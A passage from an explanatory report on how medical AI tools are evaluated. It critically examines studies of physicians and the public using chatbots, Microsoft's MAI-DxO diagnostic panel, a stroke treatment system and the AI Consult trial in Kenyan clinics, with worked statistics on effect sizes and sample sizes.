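The best combinations of models scored higher than their strongest member alone. But adding models did not always help. A weaker model revising a stronger one's answer can make it worse, and the three best combinations all ended with GPT-5.5, the strongest member. The gain from combining models is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best combinations using the same cases on which they reported the scores.

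A better score also does not show that a system would make a clinic safer. Each system received a fixed case and answered once, but a doctor using one in practice can leave out facts, ask a vague question or read only part of the reply. Additional reviewers may add useful recommendations, but a patient benefits only if the doctor acts on them, and Wu and colleagues' study of physicians suggests that doctors often do not.

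### 101 physicians and the same cases

The study, reported in the July version, involved 101 US physicians in general fields, mainly internal, family and emergency medicine. Each of them wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet search and medical references, but no AI tools.
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model available at the time when prompted for completeness.
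- **Any resource:** anything the physician liked, including AI chatbots and clinical tools.

The researchers randomised the conditions, so part of the comparison is between the same physicians' work with and without AI. The judge scored the resulting 606 plans the same way it scored the models' answers.

Physicians did modestly better in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap between those who used AI and those who did not was larger, but that comparison is less trustworthy because physicians who chose to use it may have been more thorough or had easier cases. Even with AI, physicians scored below the leading models working alone.

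This is partly because they used the chat so little. Some never opened it when it was available. Those who did usually sent a single message, and sending more did not measurably change the score.

Physicians also often left the model's useful recommendations out of their plans, though they included some appropriate actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted recommendations would have made the combined plans better than both the physicians' actual plans and the model's answers. This calculation is optimistic because the researchers used the answer key to identify the useful recommendations, while a physician at work would have to tell them apart from the model's mistakes without it.

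AMBOSS concludes from the study that clinicians should make better use of AI recommendations. But a physician who accepts more of the advice will also accept more of its errors, unless they are good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The study did not measure how often physicians notice wrong advice.

Some of the omissions in the plans might also not have occurred with a real patient. An experienced doctor may not write down routine advice that they would give the patient anyway, and the judge would mark it as missing. The physicians received almost the same instructions as the models, which reduces this problem, but a model can easily write out every routine step. No patient received care based on these plans, so the number of omissions that would have occurred in practice is unknown.

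### Members of the public

The gap was much larger for people without medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults, described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

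Three groups used LLMs, one with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+, which can search the internet. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

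The transcripts make it possible to follow where the right answer was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Participants who named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred because participants often left out information the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains but left out details that pointed to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion. The models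 were also inconsistent: when two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model had given a correct suggestion. At most about half of the participants whose model named a relevant condition named one themselves. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were shorter, but only 39% of the conditions on them were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

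All three models date from 2024, and a newer one may ask better questions and explain its suggestions more clearly. Bean told The Star that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, instead of leaving users to write the perfect prompt. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first message and a full description of the case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. NOHARM doesn't test history-taking, because a doctor has already written up each case.

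### Why the model's score is not the pair's score

Let $m$ be the chance that the model recommends an action the patient needs, $k$ the chance that the person takes up the recommendation, and $u$ the chance that the person thinks of the action when the model does not. The chance that the final decision includes it is

$$mk + (1-m)u.$$

A benchmark such as NOHARM measures only $m$. Suppose $m$ is 90%, $k$ is 70% and $u$ is 50%. The pair then includes the action 68% of the time. A model that recommends the action 99% of the time would raise this to only about 70%. Keeping the original model but getting people to take up 90% of its correct recommendations would raise it to 86%.

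Even $m$ depends partly on the user when the user writes the question. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o's $m$ fell from 94.7% to 65.7% once participants were describing the symptoms. Command R+ scored lowest of the three models on the full scenarios but highest in conversation, although the differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

The other two quantities depend on who is using the model. A dermatologist would probably think of a biopsy anyway, while a patient might not recognise its importance even after reading about it. This difference may explain why physicians gained from AI in Wu and colleagues' study while members of the public did not in Bean and colleagues', though the studies also used different models and tasks. A hospital therefore cannot use a tool's score alone, or a study of people with different training, to work out how safe its doctors will be with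 the tool.

### Trying to do without people

Bean and colleagues tested two easier ways to predict how well people would do when using a model. They first gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions on the same conditions as their scenarios. In some cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

They then replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Across the ten scenarios, their scores were unrelated to real people's scores for naming conditions, and only weakly related for choosing what to do. A developer who relied on the simulations would have misjudged both the size of the problem and which scenarios caused it. Better simulations may be possible, but someone would have to check them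 against real people first.

Bean and colleagues collected their data from real people in less than eight weeks in 2024, but Nature Medicine didn't publish the results until February 2026, almost 16 months after data collection ended. The researchers paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total.

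## MAI-DxO: testing a diagnosis system built from several AI roles

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a multi-agent system from Microsoft in which one LLM plays five doctors. It works through a medical case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results come in. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. An LLM simulated the patient in these tests, and Bean and colleagues had found that this method poorly predicts how real people use a chatbot.

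### Five doctors played by one model

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint from June 2025, describe the five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
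- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The roles pass information to one another as text. In a transcript that Nori and colleagues published, when the panel orders tests, its turn starts with the ranked list, followed by a line or two each from Dr. Test-Chooser, Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship. Dr. Checklist works silently. When the panel asks questions, its turn contains only the questions. In each round, the panel asks up to five questions, orders up to three tests, or commits to a diagnosis if it is certain enough. The answers go back to the panel, and the next round begins.

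In the version with a cost limit, a separate LLM call estimates the price of the proposed tests and the running total, and the panel can cancel tests before ordering them. A visit to the doctor costs a flat $300, and the test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel of roles, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model listed poisoning in the hospital as a possibility in the first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. It reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

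Across all the cases, however, the panel improved the cost much more than the accuracy:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a short, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no cost limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, one of the cost-limited versions | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
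| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The gain of 3.3 percentage points from a single panel without a cost limit was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. But with o3, nearly all of the lead over the physicians came from the model itself, and the five roles mainly saved money on tests. That saving is an estimate of spending up to the diagnosis, so it leaves out the further tests and treatment a patient may need after a wrong diagnosis.

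### A simulator that knows the answer

The cases come from a long-running series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which experts work through difficult diagnoses. Nori and colleagues turned 304 of them, published between 2017 and 2025, into a benchmark called SDBench. Each test runs as follows:

1. The system or physician sees two or three sentences about the patient.
2. An LLM called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file including the final diagnosis, answers questions and reports test results. It gives only what the doctor has asked for and refuses vague requests.
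3. When the system or physician commits to a diagnosis, a second LLM, the Judge, compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.

Physicians and models often asked for tests that the published case did not mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed that the test was the wrong one to order. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without labelling it as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

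The Gatekeeper's replies can be free of leaks and still make a case easier than it would be in a hospital. In the published transcript, a 63-year-old woman was short of breath and had thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered a blood test for it. The Gatekeeper invented a normal result, and the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer, to the top of its list. The panel then listed the biopsy findings that would prove that diagnosis, and the Gatekeeper invented a report with those findings. Real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive. A simulator that is given the diagnosis and writes results to fit it will probably produce fewer such setbacks, though physicians using SDBench got the same benefit.

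The Judge looks more dependable. In-house physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human participants, and disagreed with the Judge on five. They thought the Judge had been too strict in four of the five.

Patients in SDBench also describe themselves unusually well. The Gatekeeper replies in clinical language and gives only the information requested, but its answers to the right questions are complete and accurate. Bean and colleagues' participants often gave incomplete or inaccurate answers.

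### Physicians without reference books

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper to work on the 56 newest cases, which the developers had set aside while building the system. MAI-DxO's figures in the table cover all 304 cases, but this probably doesn't favour it in the comparison, because the AI systems tended to do better on the newest 56.

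The physicians could not use search engines, medical websites or AI. The published cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, but a doctor facing a puzzling case at work would look things up. The physicians were also asked to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Those who ordered more tests tended to be more accurate, so some may have done better with less time pressure.

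A more important limitation is that the comparison included no specialists, although a family doctor would normally refer cases like these to one. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or a hospital's whole team. The answer depends on where it will be used. For a clinic with no specialist within reach, the generalist is the relevant comparison, but a teaching hospital would want to know whether MAI-DxO adds anything to the specialists it already has.

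### From the preprint to *Science*

The journal version came out on 22 October 2026, about 16 months after the preprint, together with Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the journal version adds physicians who could use textbooks and online references, and a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments.

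| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases: MAI-DxO | 79.9% to 85.5% with o3 | 83% |
| Hard cases: physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Hard cases: physicians with references | Not tested | 36% |
| Emergency cases: MAI-DxO | Not tested | 80% |
| Emergency cases: physicians | Not tested | 47% |

MAI-DxO's score barely changed, but its lead over physicians shrank as the comparison became more realistic. In the preprint, it was right four times as often as the physicians. That ratio fell to 2.3 once physicians could look things up, and to 1.7 on the emergency cases. The lead is still large, but it might shrink again against specialists, whom the *Science* study did not include either.

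The new study also examined GPT-5, a later model than o3. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, retells one of the study's cases. A patient with weak legs kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with stomach surgery and a low-fruit diet, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

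The roles are written instructions, so Microsoft can switch to a newer model with little work. Nori and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a hospital would not have to redesign its system for each release. But the assessor then has a different system to test. The published cases also become less useful for testing over time. Most of the 56 newest cases appeared after the models in the preprint had finished training, so those models could not have memorised them, but a model with more recent training data might have.

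### What Microsoft has yet to show

With an accuracy of 83%, MAI-DxO got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong. The accuracy figure does not measure how often the system would contribute to harm. The Judge's scale separates a diagnosis in the right general category from one that would probably lead to harmful care, but the accuracy figure counts both as wrong. For a patient, that difference may matter more than whether the system scores 83% or 86%.

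The hard cases also include no healthy people or patients with minor complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that is not there. A panel that does well on rare diseases might order too many tests for an ordinary headache. The emergency cases are closer to everyday practice, but they are also simulations, so a biopsy cannot harm a patient and every test result arrives immediately.

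In Microsoft's comparison, MAI-DxO and the physicians worked separately, so neither score measures how well a physician would do with the system's help.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Reports from the week of publication differ on whether the study has begun. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, wrote that Microsoft had started it, while EconoTimes and 字母榜 described it as planned. EconoTimes added that Microsoft had given no start date. The partners may have agreed on the study but not yet enrolled anyone. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

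The Boston study should show whether MAI-DxO can get the facts it needs from people who are ill, worried or forgetful. When the system and the physician disagree, either could be right, so researchers would need to follow those patients until the diagnosis became clear. Showing that MAI-DxO improves patients' health would take a different kind of study, like the trial of an LLM assistant in Kenyan clinics.

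### Why five good steps can make a mediocre system

Testing each part of a multi-agent system and combining the scores looks like a quicker route than testing the whole. Suppose a system has five steps, each right 95% of the time, and the final answer is right only if every step is. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, the system is right in

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

of cases, or 77%. But that figure depends entirely on the assumptions. The table keeps every step at 95% and changes only how the errors combine and what a checking agent does about them.

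| How the errors behave | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail on the same case | 75% |
| Errors are independent and nobody catches them | 77% |
| All five steps fail on the same hard cases | 95% |
| Errors are independent; a checker finds and repairs 80% of them | 95% |
| The same checker also spoils 2% of correct steps | 86% |
| The checker shares the model's blind spots and repairs only 20% of errors | 82% |

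So an assessor who knows only that each step scores 95% can't tell whether the whole system is wrong once in 20 cases or once in four. Testing each step more thoroughly on its own would not help, because it wouldn't show how the steps interact.

The last row is a particular concern for MAI-DxO because Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis are the same LLM and have the same gaps in their knowledge. The instruction to disagree can still help when the model knows the relevant fact but has settled on an answer too early. Nori and colleagues saw the panel avoid this kind of error when they read a selection of cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. Reading selected cases is a good way to find out what a role can do, but not how often it does it. An assessor could measure the frequency by inserting a wrong conclusion into the discussion and counting how often the other roles reject it.

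The simple chain also overstates the risk of a wrong answer in one respect, because a wrong step doesn't always lead to one. In the Erdheim-Chester case, a blood test redirected the panel from its first suspicion, which it later judged to be wrong. Adding agents can help or hurt, as Wu and colleagues found when they had models revise one another's answers on NOHARM.

### Finding where a run went wrong

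In an early attempt to classify these failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues read the records of runs by several multi-agent systems, mostly on programming and mathematics tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Their classification, MAST, is unrelated to the Medical AI Superintelligence Test (also MAST) that ARISE runs.

One group of failures involves the system's design, for example when an agent ignores its role or does not know when to stop. In a diagnosis panel, Dr. Test-Chooser might keep ordering tests after the answer is clear. Another group involves breakdowns between agents. An agent may fail to pass on something the others need, such as by leaving a blood thinner out of a summary of the patient's history. The last group involves checking, where the system stops too early, skips the check, or approves a wrong answer.

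The models in those systems are now old, so the frequencies that Cemri and colleagues reported are weak evidence about current ones. An assessor can still use the types of failure to decide what to look for in the record of a run. A wrong diagnosis caused by an incomplete summary needs a different repair from one that the checker should have caught, but the final answers may be identical.

In newer work, Mishra and colleagues also argue that evaluators should score the path a system takes as well as its answer. They describe systems that search repeatedly as making a sequence of decisions, each based on what has accumulated in the system's working memory. If a false statement enters that memory, the system treats it as a finding in later steps. The model also picks its next action partly at random, so two runs on the same case can take different paths. With three possible actions at each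 of five turns, there are 243 possible paths.

Scoring the path to a diagnosis takes far more expert time than scoring the diagnosis alone. The physicians in Microsoft's preprint took about 14 steps per case, each a question or a test. If a system took as many on all 304 cases and an expert spent a minute on each step, the review would take about 70 hours. Spending a minute on each final diagnosis would take about five. Judging the steps is also harder, because a final diagnosis can be compared with a published one, but there may be several reasonable next tests for a patient with a fever.

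Few developers of medical agents have tested them on real patients. For *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to December 2025 for LLM systems that plan, use tools and correct themselves. They found 43 studies, most of them from 2025. Most of the evaluations took place in simulations or laboratories. They usually measured efficiency and diagnostic accuracy, and rarely clinical outcomes or safety. Patient outcomes would be the wrong measure for some of the 43 systems, such as those that extract data from laboratory experiments, but 18 of the systems support decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

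### A stroke system tested with physicians

When a clot blocks blood flow to the brain, doctors must quickly choose between a drug that dissolves the clot, a procedure that removes it through an artery, and standard medical treatment. The drug can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient. In a Chinese study, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents to recommend a treatment. One agent summarises the patient's record, another reasons through four steps based on clinical guidelines, and a third restricts the answer to the three treatments or "not this kind of stroke".

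They tested it on four sets of cases:

- 1,055 past cases from one hospital
- 721 past cases from a second hospital
- 144 published case reports, chosen to be difficult
- 161 new cases that the first hospital collected between February and May 2025

The framework raised the accuracy of every model tested. GPT-OSS-120B went from 72.4% to 82.5% on the pooled cases. Part of the gain may come from the answer format, since the models wrote free text when working alone, while the framework chose from four options. Averaged over the models, the share of cases with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%, and the share with an invented statement fell from 33.6% to 20.6%. The output still needs careful checking, since about a quarter of cases had an omission even with the framework.

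Yan and colleagues then tested such readers. Twelve physicians from four parts of China, ranging from junior non-specialists to stroke experts, decided on treatment for the 161 new patients. The researchers randomly assigned each case to review with or without the system's advice. They counted the final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team as the correct answer. Physicians were right 73.1% of the time without the advice and 88.6% with it. Junior non-specialists improved the most, from 60.0% to 84.6%.

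This is much better evidence than a model's score, because it measures the decisions of physicians who had seen the advice. But the size of the benefit is less certain than it looks. Yan and colleagues report that the advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.27 to 3.60. They also say that a single physician reviewed each case, which would make 161 decisions and, by a rough calculation, give an interval of about 1.2 to 6.7. An interval as narrow as theirs would take around 2,000 decisions, close to what 12 physicians would produce if each reviewed all 161 cases. The advice helped in either case, but if there were only 161 decisions, the benefit could be quite small.

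Accuracy is also a weak measure of safety here. Of the 161 patients, 112 received standard medical treatment. A rule that always recommended it would have been right about 70% of the time, nearly as often as the unaided physicians, but all 47 patients who needed a clot dissolved or removed would have missed that treatment. An assessor would want separate figures for patients who missed such a treatment and for patients who got one that was dangerous for them. Yan and colleagues call for prospective studies at several hospitals to measure the effect on patients. The 161 cases could not show this effect because the study compared the physicians' choices with the team's decision, not with how the patients recovered.

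## AI Consult in Kenya: from error counts to a patient trial

AI Consult is an LLM assistant for clinics in and around Nairobi, and one of the few such tools that researchers have tested by measuring patient outcomes. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics, introduced the first version in February 2024. The results of the patient trial came out 28 months later, after three less demanding assessments.

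| Assessment | Size | Period of care | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's audit of the first version | 100 visits | Early 2024 | July 2025 |
| Physicians' review of the first version | 1,469 visits | July to September 2024 | March 2026 |
| Quality-improvement study of the second version | 39,849 visits | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Randomised trial of the second version | 9,691 patients | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |

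### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and works without a doctor in the room. The officer types notes into an electronic record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the second version checks those notes:

1. The officer fills in a field, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on to another.
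2. The software sends the notes so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds instructions, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good responses.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

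The officer decides whether to change anything. In the trial, the model cost about 4 US cents a patient.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

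Penda did not train a model for AI Consult. Most of the work went into the written instructions and the timing of the alerts. In early tests, the tool raised a red alert whenever the patient's history was incomplete. This happened so often that Penda relaxed the rule to keep officers from ignoring alerts altogether.

### Early checks on the advice

The first version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team scored its output in 100 visits and found nothing unsafe. By the $3/n$ rule, that result would normally rule out a rate of unsafe advice much above 3%. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 later visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Chance can't plausibly explain this gap. The two groups of reviewers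 probably had different standards.

The officers were a weak safeguard because they adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). It therefore reached the final notes in 4.6% of all the visits reviewed. They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

The 58% may overstate how readily officers accept a bad new idea. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, in which GPT-4o had endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer could "adopt" that advice by changing nothing. These cases are still failures, because the tool is supposed to catch such mistakes.

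### Counting errors in 2025

For the quality-improvement study, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Officers had a month to get used to it before the main comparison, which ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians graded the written records of 5,666 visits from the whole study without knowing which officers had the tool.

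Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Going by Korom and colleagues' figures, the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. They found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that these very high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the apparent benefit. Pairs of physicians who graded the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). But random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

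A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the record. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. If two officers both ask a patient about allergies, but only one writes down the answer because an alert prompted it, that officer gets a better grade for the same care.

The results also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance, and officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached the officers and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, against 40% in the other group, where the software ran silently. The study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, so a clinic that only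 installs the software may see less improvement.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were also less likely to look for care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted, so patients' behaviour was a doubtful guide to the quality of care.

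OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The patient trial

The trial protocol, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), appeared in March, before the quality-improvement study had ended. PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored the trial with money from the Gates Foundation. Recruitment ran from 22 April to 16 July.

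The results are in a second paper by an overlapping team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Assigning officers instead of patients made sense because an officer who had learned from the tool's alerts could apply those lessons to patients treated without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347.

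The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians then reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

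Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this is roughly 23% fewer failures, but the interval is also consistent with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

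### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

News reports of the trial could give opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in failures. Both said the difference was not statistically significant.

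The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to return, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whether or not the tool works. These invented figures show how this can reverse a result:

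| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis gives the better estimate because it largely compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others.

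The adjusted figure still rests on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. These losses are large relative to the number of failures, though small relative to the 9,347 patients in the trial.

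### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The process measures based on the notes gave a clearer result. Physicians reviewed 2,000 records without knowing which officers had the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. All three differences were well beyond what chance would explain.

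But the researchers found little change in specific decisions. Officers used antibiotics correctly for 42% of patients with a fever when they had the tool and 46% when they didn't. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real effect.

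One reason for the mismatch may be that officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. A physician grading the treatment plan may then be grading GPT-4o's writing as well as the officer's care. Another reason may be that the plans improved for conditions the researchers did not examine separately.

The tool may have saved some money. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient after adjustment, more than the 4 cents the model cost, although the 4 cents excludes building and supporting the software.

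### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Bad advice can't account for most of the unjustified responses, because at least 634 were to good advice, even if every response to unsafe or neutral advice was unjustified. At least 289 came from officers who had followed part of the advice, so doing that was often not enough. The physicians in the NOHARM study also left out much of the useful advice they received.

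The review covered only alerts that appeared, so the 4.2% excludes cases in which AI Consult showed a green tick but should have raised an alert. The quality-improvement study gives some idea of how common those cases are. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green. These physicians were strict and often disagreed, but a green tick clearly did not guarantee that the treatment was correct.

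An officer may also never see a correct alert. During the first month of that study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the infant's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible at that point, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the officer had seen these ones.

### Why rare harm stayed unmeasured

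The trial was too small even for its main outcome. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as planned, although they attribute the imprecise result partly to a lower failure rate than expected. The plan was optimistic in assuming that the tool would halve failures.

The quality-improvement study suggests a smaller effect. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion as treatment errors, from 2.0% to about 1.75%, a trial would need about 46,000 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the sepsis alarm. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the researchers' plan multiplied the number of patients by 1.5. The same adjustment here gives a total of about 138,000. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public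 that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

Serious harm is rarer still. In the main analysis, 17 patients died or went to hospital in the group without the tool (0.37%) and 14 in the group with it (0.30%). To detect a reduction of one-fifth from the control group's rate, each group would need

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.00364 + 0.00291)}{0.00073^2} \approx 96{,}000$$

patients, or roughly 100,000 before any allowance for clustering. Multiplying by 1.5 brings the total for both groups to about 290,000. At the trial's pace of recruitment, that would take about seven years. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

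Independent reviewers concluded that the tool had not caused any of the serious events. By the $3/n$ rule, zero such events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate the tool would contribute to about 250 serious events a year. There is no evidence that it does, but the trial could not rule out that rate. The reviewers may also have found it harder to attribute a death to a missing alert than to a wrong one.

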